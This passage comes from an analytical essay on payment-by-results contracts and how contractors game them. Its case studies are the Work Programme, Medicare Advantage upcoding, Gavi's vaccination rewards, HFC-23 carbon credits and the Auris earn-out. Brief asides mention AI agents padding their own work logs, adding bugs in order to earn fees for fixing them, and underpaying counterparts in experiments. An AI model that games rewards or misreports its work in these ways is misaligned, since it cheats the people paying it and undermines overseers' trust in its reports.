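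The Department also lost money through a gap in another clause. It checked samples of claims for job outcome payments and if, for example, 7% of a contractor's sample failed, it could cut payment for all that contractor's claims by 7%. This had saved £21 million by March 2014. The contracts had no such rule for sustainment payments, so the Department could recover payment only for the individual claims that failed, and it estimated its losses at £11 million. Sustainment claims were also harder to check, because an employer might have to confirm the same worker's job as many as 27 times. Tax records suggested that more than three-quarters of the failed claims were for people who really were in work. The Department estimated that contractors had never claimed for about 26,000 other people who had worked long enough to qualify, either because they didn't know about the jobs or because they feared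 failing the check.

### Whether the programme helped

The main defence of the Work Programme in 2014 was that it did about as well as earlier schemes for slightly less money. The National Audit Office reported a saving of about 2%, or £41 million over the life of the programme. Payment by results also partly protected the Department when results were poor. Up to March 2014, contractors produced 29% fewer job outcomes than expected but received only 19% less money, because the Department paid attachment fees regardless of outcomes.

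Contractors could also argue that they were unable to help some people. Carter and Whitworth accept that a provider may be able to do little about a serious health condition or a town with no suitable jobs. The 12% result for disability-benefit claimants on the earlier scheme, Pathways to Work, suggests that the problem existed before the Work Programme, which was supposed to reduce it.

None of these comparisons shows the programme's impact. The Department's minimum of 33% for jobseekers aged 25 and over implies that it expected 30% to find lasting work without the programme, and the implied figure for new disability-benefit claimants is 20%. The actual results were lower, at 27% and 11%. This is more likely because the estimates were too high than because the contractors did harm, and the Department later accepted that it had set the disability-benefit minimum too high. But if the contracts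 had paid only for results above these estimates, contractors would have earned nothing from these early groups, however much they had helped.

The programme started everywhere at once, so for years there was no comparison group. Its closure provided one. Kay and Marlow compared about 20,000 jobseekers who reached 12 months on benefit in the last three months of referrals with about 19,000 who reached that point in the following three months, too late to join. Over two years, the earlier group spent an average of 17 more days in work and off benefits. Only 38% of the earlier group had joined the programme. If the whole difference came from them, participants gained an average of about 46 days of work and spent 70 fewer days on out-of-work benefits. Each £1 spent brought the government about £1.50 in lower benefit payments and higher taxes. Allowing for changes in the job market between the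 two periods, the plausible range is 30 to 63 days of work per participant and a return of £1.00 to £2.01 for each £1 spent.

This is good evidence that payment by results can coexist with a useful service, but it covers only jobseekers aged 25 and over who qualified in early 2017, when unemployment was low and contractors had had almost six years to learn. Kay and Marlow warn against applying it to earlier years or other payment groups, so it doesn't cover the disability-benefit claimants on whom contractors had cut spending. They also acknowledge evidence that people further from work received less attention.

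### Finer prices in Medicare Advantage

The obvious repair is to base prices on more facts about each person, as Carter and Whitworth proposed. American health insurance has tried this on a large scale. Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people, lets its members choose a private insurer under an arrangement called Medicare Advantage, and about 35 million have done so. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, adjusted by a risk score that rises with the member's recorded illnesses. These payments do not depend on results, but the pricing problem is the same. If the government paid no more for sick members than for healthy ones, insurers would have a strong reason to avoid sick people.

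The weakness is that insurers supply the diagnoses. If an insurer receives $10,000 a year for a member with a score of 1.0, recording a further diagnosis that adds 0.2 brings in another $2,000 a year, even if the condition needs no treatment. The diagnosis may be true. In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays doctors per service, so they have less reason to record every condition. The same person can therefore look sicker after joining a private plan, which economists call upcoding.

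Upcoding is hard to measure because people who choose private plans may differ from those who don't. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by using the average score of everyone on Medicare in a local area, whether their cover was private or traditional. They found that the average rose as private plans gained members, which should not happen if both kinds of cover record illness in the same way. They estimated that private plans gave people scores 6% to 16% higher than traditional Medicare would have. The gap was larger where insurers and doctors belonged to the same organisation, which suggests that the incentive has the most effect when it reaches the person writing the diagnosis.

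The latest official estimate is in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. MedPAC projects that scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than they would be for similar people in traditional Medicare. The government cuts every score by 5.9% to compensate, which leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion a year. MedPAC attributes the extra diagnoses partly to fuller record-keeping and partly to fraud, and says the data are often not enough to separate the causes.

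The industry disputes the size of the problem. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which represents the private plans, cites an analysis in which leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%. If that is what remains after the 5.9% deduction, the cost would still be roughly $8 billion to $11 billion a year by MedPAC's arithmetic.

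A flat 5.9% deduction is also a clumsy remedy because insurers differ so much. In 2024, eight insurers recorded scores more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare, while 16% of members were in plans whose excess was smaller than the deduction. After the deduction, an insurer that inflates its scores by 20% is still overpaid by 13%, while one that records illness exactly as traditional Medicare does is underpaid by 5.9%. The easiest way for the underpaid insurer to recover the money is to start adding diagnoses.

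Changing the formula has worked better. Between 2024 and 2026 the government phased in a new risk model designed to be less sensitive to differences in coding. MedPAC estimates that this reduced the excess by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years.

Even with very detailed prices, two people with the same risk score can cost very different amounts to treat. Those who cost less than their score predicts are more likely to choose a private plan. This can happen without any effort by insurers, for example because people who rarely see a doctor are less bothered by a restricted choice of doctors, but insurers can also design plans to deter people who are expensive to treat. MedPAC expects this selection to add $57 billion to Medicare's costs in 2026, more than twice as much as the extra diagnoses.

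## Gavi payments for reported vaccinations

Gavi, an alliance of governments, donors and UN agencies, funds vaccination in poor countries. Its Immunisation Services Support scheme based payments on results that the recipient governments reported themselves. From 2000, it offered them $20 for each additional infant they reported as having had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough).

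A government first received grants to invest in its vaccination services. From the third year, it earned the $20 for every infant reported as vaccinated above a baseline set by an earlier count. A government could therefore earn money from population growth alone. Suppose a country has a million infants and vaccinates 60% of them. If the number of infants grows by 3% and the share stays the same, the country vaccinates 18,000 more infants and earns $360,000.

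### What the auditors checked

Health workers marked each dose on a tally sheet or in a register and sent monthly totals to a district office, which passed them to the national government. The government reported the national total to the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and Gavi based its payments on that figure.

Gavi knew the figures might be unreliable, so it hired independent firms to audit them. *The immunization data quality audit* (Ronveaux, Rickert and colleagues, 2005) describes the method. Over two weeks, the auditors visited four districts and up to six clinics in each. They recounted the previous year's third doses from the clinics' records and divided the result by the number those clinics had reported to the district. If the records showed 4,500 doses and the clinics had reported 5,000, the ratio was 0.9. The auditors then divided the district's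 total by the figure held for it in the capital, and multiplied the two ratios. If the district had 19,000 doses on file and the capital had 20,000, the second ratio was 0.95 and the product was 0.855. The weighted average of the four districts' products was the country's verification factor.

A country had to score at least 80% in an audit to collect its reward. Bosch-Capblanch, Ronveaux and colleagues (2009) reported in *The accuracy and quality of immunisation information systems* that 21 of the 41 countries audited between 2002 and 2005 failed.

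This pass mark was loose for a contract that paid only for increases. Suppose a country has a baseline of 500,000 vaccinated children and reports 600,000. If auditors can trace 80% of the reported doses, they have evidence of only 480,000, fewer than the baseline, but the country passes and collects the full $2 million reward for the reported increase. The score was also imprecise. Ronveaux and colleagues give an average margin of error of 30% either way, because districts varied widely and auditors visited few clinics.

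A larger sample would have made the score more precise, but it would still have measured only whether the records agreed. Take three clinics that each report 100 doses:

| What happened | Doses given | Doses on the clinic's papers | Doses reported | Audit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic lost some tally sheets | 100 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Someone raised the total after the tally | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
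| A health worker invented doses on the tally sheet | 60 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

In the audit, an honest clinic with untidy records gets the same score as one with an inflated total, and a clinic that invented doses gets full marks. Ronveaux and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can miss doses that a health worker recorded but never gave, and say that detecting them requires checks in the community. Stock records might have exposed some invented doses, since a clinic cannot give more vaccine than it receives, but they were so poor that auditors could calculate wastage at only 32% of clinics.

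Six countries that failed had a second audit two or three years later, and all improved. Kenya, for example, went from 50% to 85%. Clinics in the six countries were keeping better records, which is useful but doesn't show that the records were true.

### The comparison with household surveys

Household surveys provide a second measure of vaccination coverage. Interviewers visit a sample of families, ask whether the children have been vaccinated and look at vaccination cards. Lim, Stein and colleagues used all the surveys they could find to estimate coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006 (*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, *The Lancet*, 2008). Most countries do not hold a survey every year, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the trend.

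They then compared the survey-based estimates with official reports. The table shows their results for the 51 countries in the scheme, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

| | Official reports | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children vaccinated | 13.9 million | 7.4 million (5.7 to 9.2 million) |
| Payments | $290 million paid | $150 million justified ($115 to $184 million) |

On these figures, Gavi paid about $39 for each additional child, almost twice the contract price.

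Lim and colleagues found that 39 of the 51 countries had overstated their increase in vaccinations, six of them by a factor of four and another ten by a factor of more than two. Eight had understated it. Niger and Mali officially reported coverage of almost 100%, but coverage measured in surveys was closer to 50%.

Official vaccination figures exceeded survey figures long before anyone paid for them. The worldwide gap in coverage was 12 percentage points in 1999 and 16 points in 2006. A constant exaggeration would not have increased Gavi's payments, because a country that always adds 50,000 children to its total also adds them to its baseline. Lim and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap widened when a country joined the scheme, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes over time, and found a statistically significant increase. Sandefur and Glassman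 later built on this analysis for 41 African countries. In a summary of their work, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, they estimate that the payments led governments to overstate coverage by about 5%.

Guinea shows how an audit of records can give a different picture from a survey. It failed its first audit with 57% and passed its second with 95%, and its clinics and districts had some of the best record-keeping scores of any country. But Lim and colleagues also list it among six countries with especially wide gaps between official and survey figures. The second audit covered only 2003 and the study ran to 2006, so the two findings may not describe the same records. They are still compatible, because a government can make its records agree without vaccinating anyone, but that won't improve its survey results. Audits have the same weakness in any contract where the contractor writes both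 the claim and the evidence for it, including one that relies on an AI agent's log of its own work.

### False reports, poor records and wrong population figures

Lim and colleagues could not tell why the gap had widened. In *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a University of Washington press release, Lim suggested that the cause was poor recording at clinics or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets.

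The timing is the best evidence for deliberate inflation. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) treats the vaccination figures as a case of governments misreporting to donors, and contrasts them with primary school enrolment, where governments were themselves misled. Official enrolment figures diverged from survey figures after funding shifted from parents' fees to government grants per pupil, which gave schools a reason to overcount. The contrast is plausible, since Gavi paid governments rather than clinics. But a national total doesn't show whether a minister, a district officer or a nurse added the extra children.

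Poor records can also explain much of the gap. When auditors asked health workers to fill in vaccination cards for 20 imaginary children, only 59% got every card right. Some clinics may have counted older children as infants, or vaccinated the same child twice during a campaign. These errors would have to get worse to explain a widening gap, but more complete reporting could also widen it. If clinics had been reporting only 80% of their doses and the prospect of payment led them to report all of them, the official count would rise by a quarter, and Gavi would pay for the increase, without any extra vaccinations or dishonesty.

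Wrong population figures are a separate problem. Officials calculate coverage by dividing doses by the number of infants, so a country that gives a third dose to 720,000 of its one million infants has 72% coverage. If officials think there are only 900,000 infants, they report 80%. This mistake distorts comparisons with surveys, but it doesn't change the number of doses, which is what Gavi paid for. It can also affect the estimate of overpayment, because a survey gives only the share of children vaccinated, and converting that share to a number requires a population figure. *Data quality of reported child immunization coverage in 194 countries* examined reports from 2000 to 2019 and found that 34% of the population figures used for this vaccine differed from UN estimates by at least 10%.

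If governments had inflated their figures for money, they should have exaggerated coverage more for the vaccine that earned payments than for others. Dolan and MacNeil (2017) checked this in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, using 71 surveys of children from 2009 to 2013. Official coverage typically exceeded survey coverage by 27 percentage points for the vaccine that earned payments and by 26 to 30 points for the others. The similar gaps suggest general errors in records and population figures. But the comparison starts after the scandal, when Gavi was already checking figures more closely, so it is weak evidence about the years Lim and colleagues studied.

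Surveys also contain errors. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, noted in *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) that some mothers forget doses, and suggested that the truth usually lies between survey and official figures. The Lancet study is therefore strong evidence that official figures became less reliable once money depended on them, but weaker evidence of the exact overpayment. It is not evidence of any one official's intent. Intent matters for the remedy because a penalty may deter false reports but won't prevent errors caused by lost tally sheets.

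### Gavi's response and the replacement scheme

Gavi suspended payments while outside experts reviewed the data. It defended its original decision to use official figures, saying its board had wanted to get timely data and to strengthen governments' own record-keeping instead of building a parallel system.

Gavi disputed Lim and colleagues' estimate of the overpayment. In *Immunisation services support ISS update*, it identified only eight countries that it might have overpaid, by a total of $30 million to $40 million, most of it to one country. It objected that Lim and colleagues had included two countries that never received a reward, mixed investment grants with reward payments, and relied on a model to fill large gaps in the data.

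The objection about grants is partly right. At $20 each, even the 13.9 million children in the official reports would have earned only $278 million, not $290 million. But the 6.5 million children in the official reports but not in the survey estimates would still have earned $130 million, although some may have lived in countries that had not yet reached the reward stage. A weakness of Gavi's own estimate is that it relies on comparing official reports with WHO and UNICEF estimates, which draw partly on those same reports. Lim and colleagues had found that the WHO and UNICEF estimates were also higher than the surveys supported.

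Gavi also said it had found no misuse of funds and had made all payments to the countries in question according to the scheme's design. These statements could both be true even if Gavi had overpaid, because the contract paid for the number of children reported as vaccinated. In March 2009 Gavi lifted the suspension for all but seven countries. The experts had advised it to calculate rewards from the WHO and UNICEF estimates, and to base them on the share of children vaccinated as well as the number. *GAVI unfreezes payments. Key criticism remains unanswered* (Development Today, 2009) reports that the study's researchers said Gavi had still not dealt with their main finding.

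This doesn't mean the vaccinations were fictitious. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* estimated from household surveys that Gavi's support as a whole raised coverage with this vaccine by about 8 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 14. The estimate doesn't separate the $20 payments from everything else Gavi funded, such as vaccines.

Gavi began to phase out the $20 payments in 2013 and added performance payments to its broader health grants. For example, it offered Papua New Guinea's government $30 for each additional child who had the three doses and $30 for each additional child vaccinated against measles (*Decision letter HSS Papua New Guinea 2013*, 2013). The government could earn each payment only if coverage with that vaccine rose, so population growth alone was no longer enough.

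Fan and McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, report that Gavi made its grants conditional on two household surveys every five years and an independent way of assessing official data. A country had to explain any gap of more than 5% between its coverage figures and say how it would improve its records.

Surveys are better at exposing large exaggerations than at measuring a year's progress to set a payment. Suppose a country has a million infants and a survey measures coverage to within 3 percentage points either way. The difference between two such surveys is uncertain by about 4 points, or roughly 42,000 children. At $20 per child, that uncertainty amounts to $850,000, while a real gain of 2 points would earn only $400,000. Surveys also describe children born a year or more earlier. A payer that wants to reward annual progress therefore needs faster figures, and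 can use surveys to check whether those figures have become inaccurate.

*Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions* reports that official and survey coverage still differed by more than 10% in 32 of 73 countries eligible for Gavi's support between 2011 and 2015. The new grants also rewarded even coverage across districts, which national surveys could not easily check. Gavi's *Annex*, a review of the scheme in Laos and Tanzania, describes this reward as a way to stop countries from neglecting places that are hard to reach. Tanzania qualified for $800,000 under this reward in both 2016 and 2017, after 92% of its districts had reported coverage of at least 90%. In 2017, 45% of its districts reported coverage of more than 100%, probably because their population figures were wrong.

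## Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

Better counting would have solved much of Gavi's problem with false reports and lost records, but it doesn't help when the contractor can change the amount being counted. Chemical factories that earned carbon credits for destroying the waste gas HFC-23 had flow meters, outside auditors and limits on what they could earn, but some still appear to have made extra gas in order to destroy it.

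HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a gas used to cool refrigerators and air conditioners and to make plastics. Factories usually vented HFC-23 unless somebody required or paid them to burn it. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let them meet part of those limits by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit represents a reduction of one tonne of carbon dioxide. The CDM counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning one tonne earned 11,700 credits. By mid-2010, HFC-23 projects had received 52% of all CDM credits, according to *Note on AM0001* by the CDM Methodologies Panel, a group of experts who advised the CDM's board on its crediting rules.

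### Why the waste was worth more than the product

A typical plant made about 30 kilograms of HFC-23 for every tonne of HCFC-22, a waste ratio of 3%. Destroying that 30 kilograms earned 351 credits. At $10 per credit, a price within the range of the factories' contracts, those credits brought in $3,510.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request for stricter rules, puts the running cost of destruction at about $0.08 per credit, or $28 in this example. It also reports that the Chinese price of HCFC-22 fell in 2008 from 15,000 yuan a tonne (roughly $2,100) to 8,000 yuan (roughly $1,200). At either price, the credits for destroying the HFC-23 were worth more than the HCFC-22.

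China took 65% of the credit revenue in tax, which would have left a Chinese factory with about $1,230 of the $3,510, still about as much as the product fetched at its lowest price. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, put the initial cost of an incinerator at about $13.6 million. The two largest projects in their study each expected more than 10 million credits a year, worth over $100 million before tax.

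### Accurate meters and an inflated baseline

The baseline was the amount of HFC-23 that a plant would have vented without the scheme. In practice, the CDM assumed that a plant would have vented all the gas it made, up to a limit. Suppose a plant would make 100 tonnes a year without credits, but makes 150 tonnes with them and burns it all. The meter correctly records 150 tonnes entering the incinerator, and the plant earns 1,755,000 credits. A third of these are for gas the plant would not have made without the scheme. Because buyers use credits to justify their own emissions, the world emits the equivalent of 585,000 tonnes more carbon dioxide than it would have without the scheme.

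If a contractor can increase the problem it is paid to remove, doing so is profitable whenever the payment exceeds the combined cost of creating and removing the extra amount. An extra tonne of HFC-23 uses up raw material for about 1.2 tonnes of HCFC-22, worth at most $2,600 at the prices above, and costs about $940 to destroy. At $10 per credit, destroying it earned $117,000. An AI agent would have the same incentive to add bugs if it earned a fee for each one it fixed in its own code.

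### The original safeguards

The CDM's experts saw this danger early. The first versions of the rules had only a loose limit on the waste ratio, but later versions, which covered most of the plants, had three safeguards:

- A plant could join only if it had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004.
- It could earn credits each year only on as much HCFC-22 as it had made in its best year of that period.
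- The waste ratio used to calculate credits could not exceed 3%, or the plant's lowest annual ratio in that period if this was lower.

The scheme excluded new HCFC-22 plants. Munnings and colleagues note that it therefore did not encourage companies to build them, contrary to popular accounts. But the exclusion gave owners a reason to keep old plants running.

The limits on output and waste also held, in that a plant earned nothing for exceeding them. A UN spokesman relied on this when he told SolveClimate News that there had been no gaming (*World Bank Caught in Controversy*). But a cap only limits how much the payer can lose. A plant that would otherwise have made less HCFC-22 or less waste than its cap allowed could still earn more by increasing that amount to the cap.

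The caps also depended on the plants' own past behaviour rather than on a comparison group. The UN announced the programme in 2003 but used figures up to the end of 2004, so managers had time to raise the output their future credits would depend on. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence from Michael Wara, an environmental law scholar, that plants did this.

### What the monitoring reports showed

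The case against the factories is based on their own monitoring reports. Carbon Market Watch analysed 163 of them in its request, and the carbon market researcher Lambert Schneider made the case in a journal article, *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011).

Of the 17 plants that had received credits, 11 kept their waste ratios at or just above their caps. Most plants' ratios had varied much more before the scheme, so this is unlikely to be chance. Another plant began below its cap and then exceeded it in every later report. The ratios at three others moved above and below their caps.

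The other two plants provide the most direct evidence. Each went through a period when it could earn no credits because it had reached its annual cap on eligible output, and both ran at much lower waste ratios during that time. One of them, Changshu Haike in China, had recorded annual ratios of 1.64% to 1.87% before the scheme. It averaged 1.1% between December 2008 and April 2009, although its output was normal. If it could have run at 1.1% all along, about a third of the credits it earned under a 1.64% cap on the ratio were for gas it didn't need to make.

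Two periods are a small sample. The Methodologies Panel noted that the ratio also depends on how hard a plant is running and on the type and age of its catalyst, so a new catalyst might explain a change in the ratio over a few months. Catalysts are a less plausible explanation for 11 plants staying so close to their caps.

Output also rose and fell with the credits available. Another Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual cap, then cut production or, in April 2008, shut down. It restarted on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The panel counted 12 plants that stopped at the cap, six that exceeded it and two that stayed below it.

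Some campaigners feared that factories were venting HCFC-22 they could not sell. Carbon Market Watch thought this unlikely because HCFC-22 had a market price. The group argued in a follow-up note, *REV0186* (2010), that the extra output probably replaced production elsewhere. Most plants in rich countries already destroyed much of their HFC-23, so moving production from them to a CDM plant would earn credits without reducing emissions.

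### Russian plants without caps

Events in Russia suggest that the caps, though flawed, had prevented much worse gaming. Russian factories earned credits through Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for countries with their own Kyoto limits. The host country could approve projects without international oversight. Two factories burned HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more potent greenhouse gas.

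*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that two of the projects applied the CDM's caps in 2008 and 2009, then dropped them in June 2011 and backdated the change to January 2010. Waste of both gases rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 to levels the factories had never reached before. Most of the increase came from higher waste ratios, not from making more product.

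A separate SF6 project at one of the factories, in Perm, never had caps. Before the plant could earn credits, its waste SF6 was 2% of its useful output. Between 2008 and 2010 it was 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the Russian projects received 28 million to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all their credits for periods without caps. At the mid-2011 price of just over €10 per credit, the excess would have been worth at least €280 million.

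The auditors did not prevent this. One firm confirmed the original project documents, which stated that the factories had burned some HFC-23 before the scheme. Another, Bureau Veritas, later confirmed revised documents stating that the factories had burned none before the scheme. It also did not object when some reports showed more HFC-23 burned than produced.

These errors make the Russian evidence harder to interpret. Official Russian figures put the country's SF6 emissions at 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects, yet the projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes a year. Schneider and Kollmuss conclude that the factories made more waste, but some of the reported increase may not have happened.

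### The operators' explanations

Scientific American's *U.N. Body Probes Cases of Paying Greenhouse Gas Emitters* reported in 2010 that companies in China and India denied manipulating their production data. Their denial doesn't answer the main accusation, which depends on the data being accurate. The owner of the Russian factories did not respond to questions.

The World Bank gave a fuller defence, which Szabo reported in *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*. The Bank had an interest in the outcome because its carbon fund had agreed to buy about $2.2 billion of credits from two of the Chinese projects under suspicion. It argued that critics had ignored operating conditions and technical capacity, that economic growth was driving demand for HCFC-22, and that credits brought in less than HCFC-22 sales. The last claim could be true for a Chinese plant after tax. Economic growth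 may explain why China made more HCFC-22, but it doesn't explain why a plant would stop production at its cap and restart on the first day of a new crediting year.

Pedro Martins Barata, vice-chairman of the CDM's board, suggested that the companies might be exploiting a flaw in the rules rather than gaming the system. That distinction matters for deciding whether to punish them, but it doesn't change the payer's loss, since the payer buys the same false reduction either way.

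Even with this gaming, the scheme may have reduced emissions by about as much as the credits implied. Munnings and colleagues compared the credits of 12 plants in China and Mexico with estimates of what the plants would have emitted between 2006 and 2013 without the scheme. In their middle scenario, the plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted even without the scheme. But they also prevented 5,941 tonnes of emissions by burning gas beyond their caps, for which they received no credits.

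This near-perfect balance depends on assumptions about growth and about whether plants would have installed incinerators anyway. Under other assumptions, the result ranges from 7,977 tonnes too much credit to 34,000 tonnes too little. The middle scenario relies on one expert's view of likely growth. It starts from each plant's emissions in 2002, so it doesn't allow for a plant that would have cut its waste ratio to 1.1%. It also assumes that plants burned all their HFC-23, but Carbon Market Watch found signs that some burned only the gas that earned credits and vented the rest.

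### The 2011 revision and the European ban

In 2010 the CDM's board stopped issuing credits to five projects while it investigated, and later suspended the crediting rules for HFC-23. The revised rules cut the maximum waste ratio to 1%, just below the 1.1% that Changshu Haike had achieved. A plant with a ratio of 1.1% would now earn as much as one with a ratio of 3%, so making extra waste per tonne of product no longer paid.

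Plants could still earn more credits by making extra HCFC-22. Carbon Market Watch had asked for a cap of 0.2% for this reason. The table shows how much each cap would add to the value of a tonne of HCFC-22 at $10 per credit.

| Maximum waste ratio | Credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Revenue before tax |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 351 | $3,510 |
| 1% | 117 | $1,170 |
| 0.2% | 23.4 | $234 |

Once the incinerator was in place, burning all the waste from a plant with a 3% ratio would cost about $28 per tonne of HCFC-22 produced. Even the lowest cap would therefore leave a good profit on destruction, while giving the plant much less reason to make extra HCFC-22.

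The CDM Methodologies Panel also wanted plants to burn gas from newer production lines that could not earn credits. *Approaches for AM0001* recommended a higher cap of 1.2% for plants that did so, provided that the extra gas burned at least matched the extra credits. The panel then looked for ways to game its own proposal. In its example, a plant makes 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 on its older lines, so the higher cap is worth 702,000 credits. Its small newer line makes 2,000 tonnes at a waste ratio of 2%, producing gas equivalent to only 468,000 credits. The owner could qualify by raising that line's ratio to 3%. The panel therefore proposed a minimum size for newer lines and a requirement that at least one already exist, so that nobody would build one just to qualify.

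The revision came too late to have much effect. It applied to existing projects only when they renewed their crediting periods, which the 12 plants in the study by Munnings and colleagues did between June 2013 and April 2016. By then the credits had lost their main market. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned companies in the European Union's carbon market from using HFC-23 credits from January 2013, apart from a four-month allowance for covering 2012 emissions. One of the Commission's reasons was that the high returns encouraged plants to keep making HCFC-22 at the maximum level the crediting rules allowed.

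The ban ended European companies' payments for real reductions as well as false ones. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the CDM plants would release the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme and stopped burning the gas. While Europe was considering the ban, China threatened to release the gas unless payments continued, according to *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases*, a press release from the environmental campaign group EIA. Munnings and colleagues suggest paying directly for incinerators and their running costs. This would cost far less than buying credits and give factories no reason to make extra gas, but whoever provided the money would receive no credits in return.

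## Earn-outs, where the payer controls the result

The HFC-23 factories could earn more by making extra gas to destroy. In an earn-out, the payer can change the result and saves money when it falls short.

An earn-out is a term in the sale of a company. The buyer pays part of the price when the sale closes and owes the sellers more if the business later reaches stated milestones, such as a level of sales or a regulator's approval. The buyer runs the business after the sale, so it can avoid the later payment by underfunding, delaying or cancelling a product. In experiments, AI agents acting as buyers have avoided payment more directly, by withholding a last payment or underpaying for adequate work.

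### Why companies agree to earn-outs

Buyers use earn-outs mainly to avoid overpaying. CRA's *Earnouts in M&A* (2026), a briefing from an economics consultancy, cites a survey in which 81.6% of investors called this an important or very important motive. Sellers accept earn-outs because they can save a sale when the two sides disagree about the future.

Suppose a company's value depends on a new product. The sellers think it has an 80% chance of success and want at least $95 million. The buyer thinks the chance is 40% and will pay at most $75 million. They agree on $50 million at closing and $60 million more if the product launches within three years. The sellers expect to receive $98 million on average, and the buyer expects to pay $74 million.

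After closing, the buyer finds that launching a few months late would cost it $20 million in lost profit. Missing the deadline would also save it the $60 million payment, so it would gain $40 million by delaying. A buyer gains from missing a milestone whenever the payment exceeds the cost of the delay, and that payment tends to be larger when the two sides disagree more about price.

Earn-outs are increasingly common. SRS Acquiom represents shareholders after they sell a company, and its *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) found earn-outs in 24% of the 2025 private-company sales it studied outside the life sciences, up from 17% between 2014 and 2022. Among biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, the share was 78%.

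### The Auris sale

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots. J&J's own robot, Verb, was badly behind schedule after years of work. Auris had two robots, Monarch and iPlatform. Monarch reaches into the lungs, while iPlatform, still in development, would operate on the abdomen, as Verb would. Auris was not looking for a buyer, and its leaders feared that J&J would favour Verb.

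J&J offered $3.4 billion at closing and up to $2.35 billion for ten milestones:

- $1.15 billion for six regulatory clearances for iPlatform, one of which Monarch could also earn
- $200 million for two clearances for Monarch
- $1 billion for two sales targets.

The sales targets counted Verb's sales as well as sales of Auris's robots. J&J offered this term to ease Auris's worries, according to the trial judgment in the later lawsuit, *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024). If only Auris's robots had counted, J&J could have moved customers to Verb and saved up to $1 billion.

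Auris needed a different protection for the clearances, because J&J would control the work needed to get them. Auris accepted the earn-out only after J&J agreed to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to achieve them. The contract defined these efforts as J&J's usual practice for its own "priority" medical devices with similar prospects. It listed ten factors J&J could consider when deciding how much effort to make, including safety, the difficulty of getting approval and expected profit. It also barred J&J from acting with the intent to avoid the earn-out and from considering the cost of the earn-out in its decisions.

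### What J&J did after closing

Within days of closing the deal, J&J began Project Manhattan, a contest between iPlatform and Verb. Eight surgeons tried seven difficult procedures on both robots over 25 days. More than 80 Auris staff stopped their planned work to get a months-old prototype ready, using quick fixes they would later have to undo.

J&J judged iPlatform more promising than Verb, then decided to merge the two. More than 200 Verb employees moved to the iPlatform team, and within a year every engineer from iPlatform's original clinical engineering team had left. J&J itself forecast that combining the robots would cause a one-year delay. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones. He approved the merger after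 the finance chief replied that the value improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment".

J&J also insisted on starting with a complex gastric bypass. Auris had planned to seek clearance for simple operations first and add harder ones later, the usual approach for surgical robots. In April 2020 J&J wrote the expected earn-out payments down to zero and booked a gain of about $984 million. Two months later it stopped offering staff bonuses for the contract's milestones, and executives told employees that the milestones had been "canceled". J&J gave up on iPlatform by the end of 2021 without ever submitting it for approval, and paid none of the $2.35 billion.

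J&J had reasons other than the earn-out. It wanted to salvage its investment in Verb and limit its robotics budget, and one executive worried that the Auris team cared more about quick clearance than about a product that would sell. That worry had some basis, since a milestone for clearing two simple operations can pay out for a robot that few hospitals want. But Will found that J&J had used the simpler approach for Velys, its orthopaedic robot, and that it welcomed the delays to iPlatform because they could spare it the earn-out payment. J&J did not challenge most of the findings about its conduct on appeal.

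J&J also misled Auris before the sale. Gorsky told Auris's founder, Frederic Moll, that a $100 million milestone for treating lung tissue with Monarch was so certain that J&J saw it as money up front. The milestone depended on a J&J catheter, and J&J's deal team had known for ten days that a patient in a study of the catheter had recently died and that regulators had begun an investigation. Auris learned of the death only after closing. The payer knew more about the likely result than the contractor did, which is the reverse of what payers usually worry about.

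### The effort clause and the duty of good faith

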